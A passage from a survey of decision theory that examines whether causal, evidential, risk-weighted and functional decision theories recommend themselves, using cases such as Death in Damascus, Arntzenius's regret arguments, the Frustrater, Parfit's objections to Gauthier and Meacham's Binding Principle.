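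| Probabilities wrong by up to *ε* | 2/(1 − *γ*) − 2/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*)) | 1.65 at any step |

Self-modification does not change these bounds, because an agent with slightly wrong utilities will keep those utilities and go on choosing perfectly by them. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too steeply. If *ε* is zero, the bound for imperfect choices is also zero, which reproduces the result of Everitt and colleagues.

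These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this far. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. Someone who really values the future as little as the agent does has no reason to worry, because by that standard the total loss never exceeds *ε*. The result matters if designers use discounting only to make the calculations manageable and care about how the agent will behave much later. An agent that knew it was imperfect might be more reluctant to modify itself, but its reasoning about whether to do so could contain errors of the same size.

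## Should a correct theory never lead to foreseeable regret?

So far we have asked whether agents would choose their own theory. A separate question is whether the theory still favours an option once the agent has decided to take it. The decision may be evidence about the world, and that evidence can make another option look better. An agent who knows this in advance can foresee regretting the choice.

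Richard Jeffrey called an option *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent supposes they have decided on it and updates their credences accordingly. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable under CDT, because someone who has decided to take both expects the opaque box to be empty and would still rather have $1,000 than nothing. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because someone who has decided on it expects the opaque box to contain $1,000,000 and would rather take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Jeffrey used the idea to defend evidential decision theory in problems like Newcomb's.

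### Death in Damascus

Some decisions have no ratifiable option. The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a version with numbers. You are in Damascus when Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted where you would be, and he must go to that city. He is never wrong. You can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000.

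| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

If you decide to stay, you become certain that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks $999 better. If you decide to flee, you become certain that he will be in Aleppo, so staying looks $1,001 better. Neither option is therefore ratifiable under CDT. EDT recommends staying, since you expect to die whichever city you choose and staying saves $1.

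In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz thinks any sensible version of CDT should let agents choose only ratifiable options. If no option is ratifiable, he says, the agent must remain undecided, and something other than a rational choice will determine what they do.

### Foreseeing a change of mind

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after the singer Edith Piaf, and states one version of it as a principle called Desire Reflection:

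present desirability of *X* = expected future desirability of *X*

Suppose you would pay 10 cents today to get coffee instead of orange juice two days from now, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to switch back. You violate the principle, and a merchant could profit by charging you for both switches. The principle allows your tastes to change. You can prefer bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow, as long as you don't expect to change your mind about what you should have for tomorrow's lunch.

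Arntzenius relies only on a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations of Desire Reflection that result merely from conditionalizing on evidence. He defends it by imagining a friend who starts with your credences and utilities and then learns something more. The friend can't tell you what they learned but can advise you how to act. You should surely take the advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

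That argument doesn't apply if your future self will differ from you in other ways. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) considers agents who foresee changes in their beliefs or preferences. He argues that they need a second-order assessment of how favourable each change would be, and proposes a decision rule that uses it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) violates even the weak principle. In Arntzenius's small version of Newcomb's problem, box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 if the predictor expected Mary to take only A. The predictor is 90% reliable. Under EDT, the expected value of taking only A is 0.9 × $10 = $9, and that of taking both is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, so EDT recommends taking only A.

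Mary types her choice into a computer. She will then see what is in the boxes, and later someone will read her choice and pay her. If she sees $10 in A, she will rate taking both at 11 and taking A at 10. If she sees nothing there, the values will be 1 and 0. She therefore knows, while typing "A", that she will soon wish she had typed "both". (Arntzenius assumes she won't fully trust her memory of what she typed, so that she can still assign a value to each choice.)

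Causal decision theory (CDT) satisfies the principle here. If Mary's credence that A holds $10 is *q*, CDT values taking A at 10*q* and taking both at 10*q* + 1. Seeing the contents will change her credence to 0 or 1, but its expected value is now *q*, so the expected future values of her options equal their present values. EDT uses credences *conditional* on each act, and a conditional credence needn't equal its expected future value.

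An evidential decision theorist can reject the analogy with the friend. A friend who had seen inside the boxes would always advise taking both, and people who follow that advice usually find box A empty.

### A bettor who knows whether she will win

Arntzenius also tries to turn "why ain'cha rich?" against EDT. Mary will bet on a long series of baseball games, of which the Yankees win 90%. She must place one of two bets on each game:

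| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents per game on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because she would win $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, EDT still recommends the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 instead of $2. So if she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to be down $7 after ten games.

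According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist would ignore the announcements, because they do not affect the games. This bettor always bets on the Yankees and can expect to be up $7 after ten games.

Ahmed and Price (2011) make two objections in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons related to Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone can coherently believe they affect the past. The case does need restrictions. Suppose a bettor plans to back the Red Sox if told she will win and the Yankees if told she will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, neither announcement can be true, so Meacham excludes such bettors from his version.

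Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains the problem in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* by separating two points of view. Before the announcement, EDT itself favours the Yankees. Afterwards it favours the Red Sox, which by then is the bet with the better return. Among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among people who hear that they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 less. Yankees backers do better overall only because they hear that they will win in 90% of games, while Red Sox backers hear it in 10%.

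Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, thinks this reply assumes EDT, because grouping bettors by what they know when they choose is a natural way to score them only if EDT is right. He would group them by facts outside their control, such as which team will win, but he admits that he can't justify this without assuming CDT. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

Another difficulty is that Arntzenius assumes his causal bettor has no credences about which bet she will place. Suppose she does have them, and hears that she will lose. If she expects to back the Yankees, she infers that the Red Sox will win, so CDT tells her to back the Red Sox. If she expects to back the Red Sox, CDT tells her to back the Yankees for the same reason. Wells concludes that a causal bettor who understands her own theory can't count on always betting on the Yankees. Like an evidential bettor,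 she would pay a small fee to avoid hearing the prediction.

The baseball case shows that information can harm followers of either theory if what they hear depends on what they are going to do, so it doesn't show that EDT is less rational than CDT.

### A fairer test of evidential decision theory

Wells offers a case that avoids this difficulty. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average, and paying for it is worth −$2,000.

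After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box, then turns a light on or off. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects you to take it for free, the light is on. If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects you to pay, the light is off. In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. You can look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

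With a perfect predictor, EDT values the options as follows after a look at the light:

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, paying for the box guarantees that it holds the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off if the box held the bill. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. If the light is off, paying is again better news. EDT therefore recommends wasting $3,000 whether the light is on or off.

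An evidential decision theorist who foresees this will pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that one-boxers get rich because the predictor gives them better opportunities. Evidential decision theorists can't give that explanation here, because the same fair coin decides what goes in everyone's box. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow's fictional two-boxer draws a related distinction and concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it.

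This case also avoids Schwarz's charge of begging the question, because EDT itself ranks following CDT's advice $2,000 above following its own before the agent looks at the light, just as it favours a commitment to refuse in evidential blackmail. Wells counts this as a failure of self-recommendation, and thinks it is worse than CDT's failure in Satan's apple because it needs only two choices instead of infinitely many.

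### Decisions that frustrate or reinforce themselves

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden distinguish two kinds of decision in which your choice is evidence about what you should have chosen. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow defines them for choices between two options. A decision is *self-frustrating* if you know that, whichever option you choose, the other would have been better. It is *self-reinforcing* if you know that, whichever you choose, the other would have been worse.

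Gallow illustrates a self-frustrating decision with a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two generals has orders to burn it, and the traveller can stop only one of them. According to history books, the library burned, so whichever general the traveller stops must be the wrong one. Death in Damascus has the same structure.

In the baseball case, the decision is self-frustrating for a causal bettor who hears that she will lose, and self-reinforcing if she hears that she will win. In the second case, deciding on the Yankees convinces her that the Yankees will win, and deciding on the Red Sox convinces her that the Red Sox will. Both bets are ratifiable, but she gets $1 from one and $2 from the other, so a lack of regret is not enough to show that she chose well.

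Andy Egan used a self-frustrating decision as a counterexample to CDT. In Arntzenius's version, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. Not pressing is worth 0. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01, but it is 0.9 given that he presses the button and 0 given that he doesn't.

CDT values pressing at 0.01 × −100 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so it recommends pressing. Once Johnny decides to press, however, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the value of pressing falls to −89. If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing would be worth 10. Many people think he obviously shouldn't press. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about that, but objects that a causal decision theorist in Johnny's position will regret either decision as soon as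 he makes it.

### Deliberating until credences settle

Arntzenius's solution develops work by Brian Skyrms, who modelled deliberation as a gradual process. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes it in four steps:

1. Calculate each option's expected utility using your present credences.
2. Become somewhat more confident that you will take the option that now looks best.
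3. Update your credences about the world to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

In Death in Damascus, suppose you start out 90% confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so you become more inclined to flee. This makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, and fleeing less attractive. Your credences settle when you are 50.05% confident of staying, because both options are then worth $499.50. Johnny's settle when he is about 10% confident that he will press the button, which makes him 1/11 confident that he is a psychopath. Pressing and not pressing are then both worth 0. (Arntzenius prints slightly different figures because of slips in the arithmetic.)

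If there are finitely many options and states, and small changes in credence never make the updated credences jump, there is at least one such resting point, or equilibrium. If there are several, Arntzenius says that an ideally rational person will be at the one with the highest utility. In the baseball case, this awkwardly leads his own theory to the same bet as EDT. A bettor who hears that she will win has one equilibrium in which she is certain that she will back the Yankees and another in which she is certain that she will back the Red Sox. The second has higher utility, so the theory has her bet on the Red Sox.

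Philosophers disagree about what you may do at an equilibrium. James Joyce thinks you may either stay in Damascus or flee. Arntzenius suggests, with some reluctance, that decision theory evaluates only your final credences about what you will do, not your acts. If your credences are right, you then have nothing to regret, but you also get no advice about where to go. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on a mistaken way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

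*Cheating Death in Damascus* objects that, on Joyce's view, you may pay $1 to flee to a city where you are certain to die. Deliberation makes you indifferent between the options, but once you settle on one, the other looks better again.

Gallow thinks a permission that disappears once someone uses it isn't a real permission. He therefore looks for *stable* theories, whose verdicts don't depend on how likely you think you are to choose each option. Evidential decision theory is stable, and so is a theory that permits any option that has a positive probability in some equilibrium. But Gallow proves that, given two modest assumptions, every stable theory violates a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle.

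Suppose someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight. Taking the bet won't affect whether it ends, and nobody will collect any money if it does. Under this principle, you can ignore that possibility and ask only whether the bet is a good one if the world survives. The principle seems hard to deny, so having to reject it is a serious drawback for a theory whose advice never changes as agents make up their minds.

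### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells designed another unstable case, in which one option seems safe. There are two boxes, A and B, and an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already divided $100 between the boxes, trying to keep it from you.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
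| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope, since people who take a box usually get nothing. CDT never recommends the envelope, because the boxes always hold $100 between them, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. Gradual deliberation doesn't lead you to the envelope either. The more confident you are that you will take it, the more confident you should be that each box holds $50. Your credences settle at one half for taking A, one half for taking B and zero for taking the envelope.

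Solomon suggests that the envelope appeals to us because we dislike risk. To show this, he combines CDT with Buchak's risk-weighted theory. Suppose your risk function squares probabilities, and you have a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 that it predicted each box. Each box is then worth 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25, so you prefer the envelope.

This only partly removes the instability. If you were certain to take the envelope, you would expect $50 in each box and would prefer either box to the envelope, so the envelope still isn't ratifiable. With a perfect predictor, an agent with this risk function who deliberates gradually will settle at about a 77% chance of taking the envelope and an 11% chance of taking each box.

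Solomon doesn't say whether it is rational to be risk-averse in this way. If it is, he argues, causal decision theorists can recommend the envelope, and if it isn't, they can dismiss its appeal as a familiar mistake. The first reply has a problem that he doesn't discuss. Pettigrew and colleagues found that agents with the squared risk function often prefer a strategy that their own theory forbids. A causal decision theorist who adopted risk-weighted theory to handle the Frustrater would therefore have a theory that undermines itself even when there are no predictors.

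### Is foreseeable regret always a fault?

Causal decision theorists can also deny that regret matters much. If you will regret every option, regret is no reason to prefer one to another. A more cautious principle would forbid a regrettable option only if another option would bring no regret. That principle would forbid nothing in the cases of Death, Johnny or the Frustrater.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce disagrees with Arntzenius about the significance of potential regrets. He argues that CDT handles Egan's cases correctly, and that Egan wrongly has agents commit before they have used all their information about what their acts will cause. On this view, Johnny shouldn't act on the initial figure of 8.9, because he already knows that deciding to press would change it.

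Some foreseeable regret is harmless. Pruss (2023), in *avoiding regrets*, reports Clare Pruss's suggestion that we should try to avoid only *final* regrets. For example, people who volunteer for an unpleasant job may know they will regret it while working but be glad afterwards. Pruss (2023) also mentions the Cable Guy paradox, in which a repairman is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon and you bet on which. The morning is as good a bet as the afternoon, but if you choose it, you are sure to regret it for a while, because the first few minutes will pass before he arrives.

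Johnny's regret is harder to dismiss, because it comes while he can still change his mind. Gallow, in a comment on Schwarz's post, gives an example in which such changes of mind cost money. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A perfect predictor has already forecast which box you will end up with and left it empty. The next box contains $100, and the one after that contains an invoice for $100.

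Suppose you have chosen A, and let *x* be your credence that you will keep it. Keeping it is worth 100*x* − 100 to you, and exchanging it for B is worth 100*x* − 60. CDT therefore requires you to pay for the exchange, whatever *x* is. You end up with an empty box and have lost $60. At the start, CDT ranks choosing B and keeping it above choosing A and exchanging it, since you get the same box without the fee. But if you choose B, CDT will require you to pay to exchange it for C.

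Schwarz replied that you should be undecided between the boxes at the start. If the predictor can't foresee how your indecision will end, you have no reason to pay for an exchange later. He agreed that the case is worrying if the predictor can foresee this.

### Regret without self-undermining, and the reverse

Mary's two-box case shows that a theory can recommend itself and still lead to foreseeable regret. Suppose she follows EDT. Before typing her choice, she thinks no other rule would serve her better, since EDT has her take only box A and that is the choice she would most like to learn she had made. But she also knows that when she sees the contents, she will wish she had typed "both".

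CDT has the opposite difficulty in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes and, however long she thinks about it, never wishes she had taken only one. She satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, because she thinks at every stage that taking both will bring her $1,000 more. Yet before the prediction, CDT recommends that she buy the pill that turns people into one-boxers, even though she doesn't expect to change her mind about taking both boxes.

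Mary's regret doesn't undermine EDT because it comes too late for her to act on. If she could change her choice after seeing the boxes, she would face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends adopting a different rule in advance. Foreseeable regret can therefore stop a theory from endorsing itself only when the agent will be able to act on the later preference.

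## Is failing to recommend itself enough to refute a theory?

CDT, EDT and risk-weighted theory each recommend something other than themselves in some cases. Whether these failures show that a theory is false depends on what we require of a true one. A true theory of rational choice might have to permit people to keep using it. Or it might only have to be right about which choices are rational, even if people would do better by using something else.

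### Arguments that a self-undermining theory is false

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis argues that immodesty is "a necessary condition for stable trust". Suppose you want your estimates to be as accurate as possible, and you trust a method that rates a rival as more accurate than itself. If you trust the method, you will accept this estimate too and switch to the rival. If the rival rates another method higher, you will switch again, and you can stop only at an immodest method, meaning one that recommends itself.

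This argument assumes that you can't take a method's advice to switch and still trust the method. That is true of methods of forming beliefs, because someone who switches from λ = 2 to λ = 1.5 no longer has the credences that the first method prescribes. The assumption is less clearly true of decision theories. A causal decision theorist who takes the one-boxing pill has followed CDT's advice. When she later leaves the $1,000 behind, she can still believe that CDT is correct and that she is making a mistake.

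Pettigrew and colleagues offer an argument that doesn't rely on trust. Suppose a self-undermining theory is correct, so that it forbids exactly the options that are impermissible. It forbids choosing in line with the theory, so choosing that way is impermissible. But surely it can't be impermissible to choose in line with the correct theory of rational choice, so the self-undermining theory is not correct.

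The premise about the true theory is crucial, but it needs some qualification. As Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge, using the true theory might take much more effort than using a simpler approximation that is nearly as good, people might make mistakes in applying it, or they might be unable to use it at all. None of this explains why risk-weighted theory rejects its own choice in the Allais case, where following a strategy takes no effort and never goes wrong. The premise also doesn't require *every* way of following the true theory to be permissible. E-Admissibility forbids Alice's coin-tossing strategy but permits other ways of following the theory, so the argument doesn't refute it.

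Pettigrew and colleagues also argue from conflicting advice. Suppose the investor has to choose between Safe and Risky, and her theory requires Risky. If she could have decided beforehand how she would choose, the same theory would have required her to plan to pick Safe. So if the theory is correct, rationality requires her to plan to do something irrational. Such conflicts are familiar from cases of temptation. Ulysses has good reason to pay his sailors to tie him to the mast, because the Sirens will distort his desires or his judgement. But the investor expects to keep the same utilities, update normally and choose rationally, and she would still want to commit herself to Safe in advance.

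The two pieces of advice don't contradict each other, since they concern different choices at different times. The argument therefore needs the further premise that rationality never produces this kind of conflict, at least when a plan matters only because of what it picks. That is plausible here. Between the two choices, the investor learns only that she will have to pick a stock, which tells her nothing about the company. (A resolute chooser avoids the conflict, but only by picking Safe when the theory, applied at that moment, requires Risky.)

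### Does causal decision theory escape?

Pettigrew and colleagues exempt cases in which choosing a strategy affects, or is evidence about, which problems the agent will face or what the options are worth. The one-boxing pill is such a case, because CDT recommends taking it to get the predictor to put money in the box.

This exemption resembles the qualifications the argument already needed. If using the true theory can be a bad idea because it is slow or difficult, it can also be a bad idea because someone penalises people for using it, as Newcomb's predictor in effect does to two-boxers.

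The argument therefore doesn't apply to CDT's failure in Newcomb's problem. The exemption covers the time before the predictor acts, and after that CDT endorses its own choice. The argument doesn't apply to EDT's failure with transparent boxes either, because the predictor fills the boxes according to how it expects the agent to respond to seeing what's in them.

Satan's apple is harder to classify. The exemption doesn't seem to apply, because Satan offers Eve the same pieces whatever rule she follows. But Pettigrew and colleagues consider agents who make a single choice from a single problem, whereas Eve makes infinitely many choices whose results depend on one another. A critic therefore needs a broader premise than theirs to refute CDT with this case. Refuting CDT with the pill requires the claim that the true theory would recommend itself even when other people penalise its users.

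### Making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives reasons to reject that claim. He discusses the Self-interest Theory, according to which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. In one example, a robber orders a father to open his safe within five minutes and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he doesn't. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the father opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the father refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

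The father remembers reading Thomas Schelling on the strategy of conflict, and drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit thinks any plausible theory would recommend that the father take the drug, although it would also count what he does under the drug's influence as irrational. Refusing the drug would be irrational too, so he can't avoid acting irrationally. An acceptable theory can therefore require people to make themselves irrational, and can leave them with no way to avoid acting irrationally.

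A theory might even recommend that people stop believing it. Suppose nobody could hide their intentions. People who never acted against their own interests would then miss out on agreements that depend on trust. They might do better if they believed that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for them. If so, the Self-interest Theory would recommend acquiring that belief. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing, and denies that this makes it false. He sees no reason to assume that the best theory recommends believing it, though it would be natural to hope that it does.

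In these examples, a disposition has benefits apart from the acts it leads to. The drug helps because the robber can see that threats are pointless, and being trustworthy helps because other people can detect it. The same is true of Kate, Parfit's example of a writer who works until she collapses because she cares so much about her books. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she would work less hard only if she cared less, and then her work would bore her.

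Parfit sets aside cases in which people do badly because of their acts, since he thinks these show only that people are bad at following the theory. The risk-sensitive investor, however, follows her theory perfectly, and her strategy ranks badly only because of the options it leads her to choose. Parfit's examples show that a true theory needn't *always* recommend itself, but they don't undermine the restricted premise that Pettigrew and colleagues use.

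### From a rational disposition to a rational act

David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. He defended constrained maximisation, the theory that people should keep mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the prisoner's dilemma and otherwise maximise their own utility. Gauthier argued that agents should accept this theory, and concluded from this that it is correct (Darwall 2022). If this inference is sound, a theory that recommends accepting a rival is false.

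Parfit replies with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One of them always carries out threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threats pointless. Then the bomb's owner forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but is irrational to act on it now.

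Gauthier at first accepted this consequence but later revised his view. One principle of *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) is that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never had it (listed in MacIntosh 2022). The principle allows a traveller who got a lift out of the desert by promising $1,000 to pay, because paying leaves the traveller better off than still being in the desert. But it usually forbids carrying out a failed threat, because doing so would leave the person who made it worse off than if they had never intended to.

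In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), Parfit adapts his story to this kind of view. In the new version, ignoring threats once saved the former slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has still done more good than harm, so on this view it would still be rational to die for the coconut minutes before being freed. Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be useful *at the time of acting*. But then the traveller should break the promise on reaching home, because a trustworthy disposition helps people to make agreements but may not help them once they have to pay. Gauthier would lose the conclusion he most wanted, that it is rational to keep such promises.

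Parfit also reports an objection from Shelly Kagan. Suppose the Self-interest Theory recommends believing Gauthier's theory. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict about which acts are rational. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for Gauthier's theory. For the same reason, CDT's recommendation to install a one-boxing rule is no evidence for EDT or for a policy-based theory. But the objection doesn't answer Pettigrew and colleagues' argument against self-undermining theories, because they use a theory's recommendation only against the theory itself.

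Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among the people who explored similar ideas before functional decision theory (FDT), but not all of Parfit's objections to Gauthier apply to FDT. In a revised version of the robbery, the robber watches the father take the drug and knows what it does. The father then burns his manuscripts *because* he wants to preserve them, which does nothing to drive the robber away. Parfit points out that Gauthier has to call this rational, because it results from an advantageous disposition. FDT doesn't imply that it is rational, since the robber's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the father burns anything. But FDT does recommend keeping the coconut if people rarely threaten those who would ignore them, and Parfit and the defenders of FDT disagree about that case.

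### Criteria and procedures

Parfit's position relies on the difference between a criterion of rational choice, which specifies which options are rational, and a procedure, which is a method someone uses to decide. He makes the same point about consequentialism, the moral view that people should do whatever makes outcomes best. If everyone were always disposed to do this, outcomes might be worse, because much of our happiness comes from acting on strong desires, including those involved in loving particular people. Consequentialism could therefore be the right criterion even if it is a poor procedure.

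We can understand CDT as a criterion or as a procedure. The criterion counts an option as rational if no alternative has better expected effects. The procedure is to estimate those effects before every choice. If a predictor is about to examine the agent, then by that criterion the agent should replace the procedure. This makes CDT self-effacing, but it doesn't follow that CDT is wrong about which acts are rational.

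Critics object that this defence gives up what made CDT attractive. Many people accept CDT because they think it can't be rational to turn down a guaranteed $1,000. If CDT recommends becoming someone who turns it down, the critics see little reason to keep CDT as a criterion.

A causal decision theorist can reply that every theory must give up something. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to take both of Newcomb's boxes if they are transparent, even though people disposed to take only one can expect far more money. So a theory that accepts the principle and ranks dispositions by their expected payoff will sometimes recommend its own replacement. Causal decision theorists keep the principle and accept that their theory is self-effacing, while defenders of policy-based theories reject the principle.

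The only obvious way to decide between these views is to ask which drawback seems worse. Or perhaps no single criterion is correct, because no theory can have every property we want. Similarly, Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system for ranking three or more candidates satisfies every condition on a short, reasonable-looking list.

Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favour that an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily. As an argument that a correct theory should endorse its own use, this assumes that the best criterion of rational choice must also be the best procedure for making decisions. A causal decision theorist can deny this and still agree that an engineer should build an agent that refuses to pay blackmailers. The argument is more persuasive as an appeal to simplicity, since FDT uses one principle both for choosing acts and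 for choosing what kind of agent to be. Simplicity is a reason to prefer FDT, but it does not prove that CDT is false.

The distinction is less useful to defenders of risk-weighted theory. In the test that Pettigrew and colleagues use, two procedures that pick the same options have the same value. An inconvenient method therefore can't explain why risk-weighted theory rejects the strategy of picking Risky, the choice that its own criterion requires.

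### Did the predictor reward irrationality?

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their main case for FDT on how much its followers gain, much as evidential decision theorists do when they ask their opponents "why ain'cha rich?". The standard reply, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave, is that a predictor who foresees irrational behaviour and pays people for it in advance makes irrational people richer without making them any less irrational.

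Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying. It shows that causal decision theorists can consistently explain their poverty, but it gives evidential decision theorists no reason to change their minds. They think it is rational to perform an act that a predictor reliably rewards in advance.

Causal decision theorists also appeal to an analogy in which a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing to smoke won't remove the lesion, so it would be foolish to give up the pleasure. Similarly, they argue, refusing the $1,000 won't put anything in the opaque box.

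Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a test that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, in which a causal decision theorist is offered two binding commitments. The first is to take only one box, and it starts before the prediction. The second is to refuse to smoke, and it starts before the cancer spreads. She will accept the first, just as she would buy the pill, but reject the second, because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without making her any healthier. So even by CDT's standard, the two problems differ in an important way.

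The test shows that a commitment can influence a predictor but not a lesion. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still say that the analogy holds once the predictor has left. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger objection to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. The two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational, so the claim can't settle the matter by itself. It could explain why a rule does well in one unusual problem if we already knew the rule was bad.

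Causal decision theorists can also cite cases in which agents who follow EDT end up poor, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and the series of baseball bets. Whether these cases count against EDT depends partly on what we should conclude when an agent does badly only because it couldn't commit to a choice beforehand.

### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who introduced Satan's apple in 2004, did not think it counted against standard decision theory. In a passage that Meacham quotes, they conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". From this, Meacham derives the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory.

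Suppose that each time Satan offers Eve a piece of the apple, he also lets her bind herself to a plan for the remaining pieces. If she commits to taking the first *n* pieces and no more, she gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the apple and stays in Eden. No number is best, because one more piece is always slightly better. Meacham therefore assumes that decision theory permits any plan whose value is close enough to the limit. Eve then loses Eden only if she can't bind herself, so under the Binding Principle her loss doesn't count against CDT.

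Binding in this sense is an extra option that leads directly to the result of a whole plan. Willpower is different and wouldn't help an Eve who follows CDT, because CDT requires taking every piece and she would do so without wavering.

Under this principle, other failures wouldn't count against a theory either. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to one-boxing before seeing the transparent boxes, and to backing the Yankees before hearing any predictions. Meacham concludes that, if we consider only agents who can bind themselves, CDT and EDT are both appropriately self-recommending. But causal decision theorists who can bind themselves still don't get rich if the predictor made its forecast before they were born. The principle would therefore strengthen "why ain'cha rich?" as an argument against CDT, because it would remove the cases in which EDT's followers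 do worse.

It would also excuse CDT in Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus. A man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until nightfall. If he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back. He wastes four hours like this before he has to go to the nearer city. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city at the start and spend those hours resting.

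Meacham doesn't discuss risk-weighted theory, but the Binding Principle seems to excuse it too. An investor who could bind herself before learning whether she would have to choose would bind herself to Safe. So if the principle were true, self-undermining would not be an objection to many of the theories that fail the test.

Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the power to bind itself changes the decision problem. He compares this move to a reply that some causal decision theorists make about Death in Damascus. They say that if the man could choose his city with a coin whose result Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50% chance of survival and no reason to keep changing his mind. Such a coin would be useful, but he doesn't have one, and he still needs advice. Omniscience would be useful too, but we don't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

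The principle also needs a restriction so that it doesn't excuse absurd rules. Meacham credits Elga with pointing out a rule under which agents maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and *minimise* it if they can't. Its terrible advice affects only agents who can't bind themselves, so the unrestricted principle would excuse the rule. We can exclude such rules by considering only those that depend on the agent's credences, utilities and options.

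Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if *no* rule could avoid it without a binding commitment. CDT's bad results still count against it, because other rules do avoid them. For example, cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces even if she never made a commitment.

This argument depends on which alternatives count. A rule of never eating apples would also keep Eve in Eden, but its success is hardly evidence against CDT. Cohesive decision theory is a more serious rival, but it keeps Eve in Eden only by permitting her to refuse a piece that would make her better off whatever she did about the others. A causal decision theorist who thinks each such refusal is irrational will say that no *correct* rule could keep her there. Meacham's objection that binding changes the problem doesn't depend on this dispute, and it is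 reason enough to reject the Binding Principle as he states it.

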